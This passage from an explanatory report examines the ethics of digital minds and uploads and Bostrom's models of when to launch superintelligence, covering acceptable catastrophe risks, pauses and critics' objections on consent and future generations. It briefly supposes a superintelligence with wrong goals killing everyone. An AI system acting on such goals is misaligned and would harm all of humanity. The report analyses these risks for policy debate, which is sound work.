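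Many of these lives would also be extremely short. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says uploads would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most would be copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 copies running at all times and deletes each one after four hours of its own experience. It would delete about 2.2 million copies a year if they ran at human speed, and 2.2 billion if they ran 1,000 times faster.

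Hanson expects uploads to evolve to see the ending of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Shulman and Bostrom say that ending many such copies might instead amount to a vast number of early deaths, since each copy is a mature mind that could have lived much longer. Parfit's view of survival supports Hanson as long as a nearly identical copy lives on, but a copy who did not share that view could spend her last hour terrified.

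### Would anyone employ an upload?

Hanson's economy depends on uploads being the cheapest way to get skilled work done, but present estimates suggest they would be one of the most expensive. Running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per hour of human-equivalent work if it ran at five times human speed. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the upload would be at least 40 times as expensive as the person it replaced.

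AI makes the comparison much worse for uploads. If an upload needed four hours of its own time to write a 2,000-word memo, the memo would cost $32,000, while an AI model can write one for a few cents. Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. Engineers might compress uploads into smaller programs, but they can also compress AI models, which do not have to reproduce anyone's memories.

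Hanson's 1994 article assumes that AI turns out to be very hard, so none of this refutes it. He says the age of uploads would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. Such AI now seems likely to arrive before the first upload, so his world of copied lawyers will probably never exist.

His reasoning about wages could still apply to AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues it is highly plausible that competition from AGI will eventually push human wages below what people need to live on. Uploads would face the same competition with much higher living costs, so they would have to live on savings, gifts or public support. Even if the price of computing halved ten times, running an upload would cost about $350,000 a year, which is the income from $10 million invested at 3.5%.

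Nobody could make money by enslaving unemployable uploads to do ordinary work, but companies would also lose a commercial reason to keep them running. A company with no use for its uploads might switch them off if they ran out of money.

### Suffering without an exit

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites Brian Tomasik, Lukas Gloor and others for the worry that people will treat conscious systems as mere tools and so cause large-scale suffering. This worry does not depend on Hanson's economics. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds entirely within a private computer, without neighbours hearing anything. Hanson adds that torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. An owner might also cause suffering unknowingly, since a person who believes that software cannot feel would see no reason to check whether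 it does.

Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He thinks uploads might therefore prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls that destroy the brain inside if anyone breaks in. Such a skull would let a captive die rather than be copied, which she could not do on somebody else's server, though it would not help if the pirates already had a backup.

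Cheap AI makes most of this slavery unprofitable, but other motives would remain. A kidnapper could threaten a copy to extort money from the original, and researchers or game designers could want realistic human reactions to pain. Few sadists could afford to run even one victim at present prices, but computing will get cheaper. If the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, an hour of happiness could not make up for an hour of torture. The suffering of a small proportion of captive uploads could then outweigh the happiness of a much larger number of contented ones, at least on views that add up pleasure and pain.

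### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who said they had no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

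The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible at 90%, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median estimates of the chance that one will have been created were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among the seven forecasters, who are too few to represent forecasters in general.

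Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system that appeared by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Number of humans | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
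| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are so much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that the chips used to train an AI system could run many copies of it as soon as training finished. This would not work nearly as well for uploads, because a trillion of them would need 500 million times as many chips as the world will have at the end of 2026. If the supply kept growing two and a half times a year, the growth rate in one forecast for 2027, reaching that number would take about 22 years.

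Participants were cautiously hopeful about how digital minds would fare ten years after the first one appeared. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their median rating of overall welfare was 5 and the mean was 4.4, while about a fifth expected it to be negative. Optimists thought that developers would design them to be happy, partly because happy minds might work better, or that digital minds could change themselves. Pessimists expected developers to care about usefulness and obedience instead. They also feared that training might be painful and that users would mistreat minds they did not recognise as conscious.

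These answers are only indirect evidence about uploads. Participants gave a median probability of 88% that a brain simulation could be capable of experience, and 70% for a machine-learning system. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, against 50% for machine learning. An upload would have some advantages over a new kind of AI, because she could complain in terms her friends understood and they would have known her before the scan. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part.

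Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of consciousness by counting systems that look like minds. He uses five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to act in complex environments, an ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. For some estimates, he scores each trait from 1 to 3 and weights a system by

mindedness = (total score)² ÷ 225

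A total of 10 counts about twice as much as a total of 7, because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. The formula gives simple programs a lot of weight, since one with the lowest score on every trait would still count as a ninth of a full digital mind.

Shiller uses the likely demand for such systems and the likely supply of chips to estimate that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several powers of ten. In the median case, most would be consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. Uploads could be a tiny minority, and laws written for game characters might determine how people treat uploads.

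### Good conditions, or a perfect prison

A superintelligence could help uploads by finding the faults in their update rules, making uploads cheaper to run and building whatever surroundings they wanted. It might also make society rich enough to support uploads who cannot earn a living.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds could multiply freely, a basic income paid equally to every mind would soon run out, or shrink until humans could not live on it. They suggest a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. If superintelligence made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be a hundred times today's total output. A society could reserve a similar share for uploads.

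A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom mix up the claim that a single digital mind might benefit enormously from resources with the claim that there might be a huge number of ordinary digital minds. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that many small benefits to different minds cannot justify letting one person starve. Such a person could accept that digital minds would gain more in total and still refuse to give them everyone's food.

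Generous conditions would also have to last. Suppose an upload runs at 1,000 times human speed, and the institutions that protect her have a 0.1% chance of collapsing in each year she experiences. After one calendar year, the chance that they had collapsed would be 63%. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could make institutions far more stable, because exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a law could keep enforcing it indefinitely. They note that the law could protect minority rights or keep a tyrant in power.

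A tyrant might not need to make uploads suffer, because he could edit them to love him, much as the rulers in *Brave New World* condition their citizens to be content. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating large numbers of happy digital minds that want to preserve a fair settlement, but they recognise that there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent, even when the settlement is good.

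To protect uploads from cruelty on private computers, someone would have to be able to inspect those computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that would search a machine, report any crime and then erase their own memories of everything else. This would protect privacy better than a human inspector could. But a government that controlled the inspectors could use them to find every upload who had escaped it.

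## Should superintelligence be hurried so that people alive today can live longer?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would end ageing soon after it arrived, each day of delay would deprive some of those people of centuries of life. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, think this is almost certain, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they call for a global ban on developing it. Bostrom replies in his 2026 paper on timing that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

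He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table but will probably die within months without the operation, whereas someone playing Russian roulette is healthy and can put down the gun. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the surgery is, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, and how good life would be afterwards.

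Bostrom makes this comparison from a person-affecting view, and in practice he counts only people already alive. On that view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but not because it would prevent future generations. He does not claim that this view is right all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of the right view and is worth working out separately.

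### The 97% limit

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years with it, because they would stop ageing. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, launching raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The general test also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

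Here m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The test compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Hardly anyone has to choose between those two options, because people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer.

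### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. If the launch happens after t years, average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t)) / m₁

where p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at that time. The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well.

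Waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more deaths than it costs. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19%. At that point another year's research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, and about 2% of people would die during the year who would otherwise have lived to benefit. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

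Bostrom adds three refinements. He discounts future years by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. He assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. He also gives each extra year less value than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In his version, a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above.

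| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With extra years counting less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays are fairly short, but the risks at launch are sizable. In the bottom row, people who start with a risk of 50% or 80% launch when it is still about 21%.

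Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. It rises to 72% if life would be twice as good, then falls to 61% if extra years also count for less. Someone who cares only moderately about the distant future therefore has no reason to accept a risk close to 97%.

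### How many people die during a delay

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But the actual risk is low for most people and rises with age. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. A 2.5% rate would mean more than 200 million deaths a year.

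This matters a great deal for short delays. Real death rates can be put into Bostrom's first model, with the risk still falling by 10% a year. If the death rate among people now alive starts at 0.75% and rises to about 1% over the next 16 years as they age, the best delay is roughly 17 years instead of nine for a 50% initial risk, and roughly ten years instead of eight months for a 20% risk. By these estimates, another year's delay is now worth it for existing people if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point, though nobody knows whether a year of safety research would achieve that.

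The best launch date also depends on a person's age. Under Bostrom's formula, an 85-year-old with six years left should want to launch when the risk falls to about 61%, while a child with 70 years left should wait until it reaches 11%. If progress cuts the risk by a tenth each year, those dates are 16 years apart. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

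He considers the opposite view that a life is full at about 70 and further years add little. This would favour waiting, since the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. He rejects it because extra years at 80 are unappealing mainly when people expect to be ill, and superintelligence is supposed to make them healthy. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

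### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

Bostrom's most detailed model separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for almost four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% from then on.

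If the risk is 50% today, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. The risk would fall to about 39% by the time AGI arrived and 20% by the end of the pause. If people could also speed up the development of AGI, the best plan in the model would be to get it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch at a risk of about 26%, but 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

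Safety tests could improve on a fixed pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and people wait longer if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests help only if the people in charge will act on bad results.

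The advice to hurry is dangerous if the pause never happens. Someone who got AGI immediately and launched it without pausing would take the full 50% risk, compared with 39% for someone who neither hurried nor paused. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he says any lead is now only a few months. A 1.3-year pause would therefore probably need an agreement between competitors or governments.

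Bostrom is wary of such agreements. A national ban might push the work into the military or to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly and dangerously when it ended. A ban could also become permanent, because the people who control it will usually be neither very old nor very ill and might always prefer to wait a little longer. A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, answered that many of these scenarios describe failed pauses, and that countries control nuclear material without living under global totalitarianism. Both points are fair, but anyone who proposes a pause has to consider that it could fail.

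### If superintelligence is not the only way to live longer

The 97% limit assumes that superintelligence would certainly stop ageing and that nothing else could. The table shows how changing either assumption affects the limit. All rows except the first are this report's own calculations, not Bostrom's.

| Assumption | Years left without superintelligence | Years left if the launch goes well | Highest risk worth taking |
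|---|---|---|---|
| Only superintelligence stops ageing, and it certainly does | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Other medicine adds 80 years | 120 | 1,400 | 91% |
| Superintelligence has a 10% chance of giving 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves 40 | 40 | 176 | 77% |
| Other medicine has a 25% chance of giving 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves 40 | 380 | 1,400 | 73% |
| Other medicine gives 700 years | 700 | 1,400 | 50% |
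| Other medicine gives 1,400 years | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0% |

The limit depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans. Ordinary medical progress barely changes it, but a good chance of ending ageing by other means changes it a lot. The 77% limit also applies if superintelligence is certain to produce the therapy but only one person in ten ever gets it. Several readers objected that Bostrom's model gives the therapy to everyone, although the rich might keep it for themselves.

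Even 50% is far more risk than most people would consider taking. The table therefore does not refute Bostrom's claim that a fairly high risk could be worth taking if the only alternative were to give up superintelligence forever. Other medicine matters more in deciding when to launch, because people who are not ageing can wait.

Bostrom accepts this. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could put off superintelligence for 50 years at about the same risk of death as they now face by waiting less than ten. The therapy would not have to exist yet, as long as people had good reason to expect it.

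He also tests an extreme case in which mortality falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI exists but before anyone launches it. The table gives his best pauses for the five-year scenario.

| Risk today | Ordinary mortality, 3% discount | Very low mortality, 3% discount | Very low mortality, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
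| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

Bostrom says the change at a 3% discount rate is not dramatic, because most of the safety gains come early in the pause and discounting now matters more than death. With mortality this low, about 0.07% of people die each year, but people discount the future by 3% a year, so impatience accounts for nearly all of the loss from waiting. People who expect to live for 1,400 years might well be less impatient than that.

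Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to achieve radical life extension without superintelligence. One reader complained that he models safety research in detail but gives the alternative to superintelligence only a few paragraphs, so his main tables in effect treat its chance of success as close to zero. Another asked why he leaves out brain preservation, which would let some people wait even after death.

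Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or ageing research would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks there is a decent chance that present methods of cryonics already work, but hardly anyone uses them. He says research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence may speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early. He also warns that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people during a long wait. His replies are reasonable, but they omit the most important number, which is the chance that other medicine will end ageing within a person's lifetime. Someone who puts that chance at one in four should want a considerably later launch than his main tables suggest.

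### Killing 97% so that 3% can live long

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A reader pointed out that if someone could give 3% of people more than 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%, the simple test would treat this exactly like a 97% chance that everyone dies, and approve of both. Almost everyone would call the killing an atrocity. The reader added that anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the surviving 3% could have children.

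Bostrom answered that the simple test shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He also said that killing a random group of people might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, which the killing would produce but the gamble would not.

The critic replied that very large risks are also acceptable under Bostrom's later models. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy in the timing model is highest, at 774 years, when the system is launched with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. Adding up years of life cannot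 settle whether a risk is acceptable, because it leaves out consent, which is what makes risky surgery acceptable.

### What people want for their children and the world

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that most people want things the model leaves out. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that worries about the end of the world belong in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has postponed and may never write.

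He says that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so these preferences roughly cancel out. This seems too hasty, because most grandparents would give up more for a grandchild than they would want the grandchild to give up for them. Many people also care about grandchildren who have not been born yet, and an early launch that went wrong would prevent them from existing.

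Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who gets in the way, and said that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have risked humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality. To test whether governments think this way, he imagined asking politicians about a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and he was sure they would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments still act more as if they cared only about living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. Both are probably right, because governments can care somewhat about future people while caring much more about living ones.

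Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the delay in Bostrom's first timing model. One reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People could then expect to live for 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. With the same 10% sacrifice, the delay was at least four years in every case Bostrom had considered.

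### Consent and misuse

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept such gambles. He thinks they would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model might reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Haggstrom calls this paternalism, and he does not favour a kind that seeks long lives for people at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

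Haggstrom would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and the survey evidence gives him some support. Most American adults in the Pew survey did not want treatments to slow ageing, even though the question mentioned no risk of extinction. A doctor could not operate on those people just because the operation would raise their life expectancy. But a majority vote to launch would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no, and a vote against launching would deny some dying people a chance they wanted.

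Kulveit made a similar complaint, and Bostrom replied that one can work out which choice serves people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is true, but it means the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent. In a hospital, the surgeon explains the odds and the patient decides whether to have the operation.

Haggstrom also fears that policymakers will misuse the paper. Bostrom can say that he was only exploring the person-affecting view, but readers may remember the surgery comparison and the slogan and forget the conditions. Bostrom agreed with Kulveit that this was plausible. He said he had no particular talent for staying on message, and that his work would probably lose what value it had if he tried harder. The paper states its limits in its title and text, and says that it does not support any particular policy, but a busy official may not read past its unqualified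 claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues from an impersonal view that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that future, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On this view, a delay of a few decades hardly matters, even though billions of people would die of old age during it.

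This reasoning can also justify terrible things. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Taken literally, this would permit killing nearly 100 million people to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Haggstrom was already uneasy in 2016 about politicians taking that claim literally, and he worries even more about them acting on the new paper.

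Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, rejects the impersonal view for this reason. If 10²³ people might one day exist, everyone now alive makes up less than a ten-trillionth of the total, and Barnett thinks no moral theory that treats living people as negligible deserves to be taken seriously. He believes the risk from AI is low, but says he would reject the impersonal view even if the risk were higher. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, he argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress.

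Others replied that delaying a cure is different from causing a disease. A scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure has not harmed the patients, whereas a factory that released a carcinogen has. Barnett answered that a law against AI development is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. But that surgeon endangers nobody else, while people who want a pause think this operation might kill everyone in the hospital. If so, stopping it would be reasonable even though the patient might die.

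Barnett has a good objection to counting every possible person equally. It has much less force against people who simply want humanity to continue and would accept a somewhat shorter expected life to make that more likely, because they do not need to know how many people might live in the next billion years.

### Paying for research on ageing instead

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing quickly and wants to avoid gambling on it. In *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, he proposes that the hundreds of billions of dollars companies spend each year trying to build superintelligence go to longevity research instead. He estimates that this would increase the field's funding at least a hundredfold, and expects it to end ageing much sooner than waiting for superintelligence would.

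Nobody can move the money invested in AI to research on ageing. Investors fund AI because they expect a profit, and most would not fund biologists instead if governments banned superintelligence. Ageing research also could not use a hundred times its present budget straight away, because it would first have to train researchers and build laboratories, and its trials would still take years. But governments could easily spend more on it than they do now. In 2024, the US National Institutes of Health spent about 1% of its budget on research into the biology of ageing, an eighth of what it spent on research into neurodegenerative diseases.

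Such spending could help even if it did not end ageing. Halving the death rate at every age would add only about eight years to adults' lives, but it would halve the deaths during each year of waiting for safer AI. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would grow from nine years to 15, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 10%. The people who decide when to launch would also have less reason to hurry for their own sakes.
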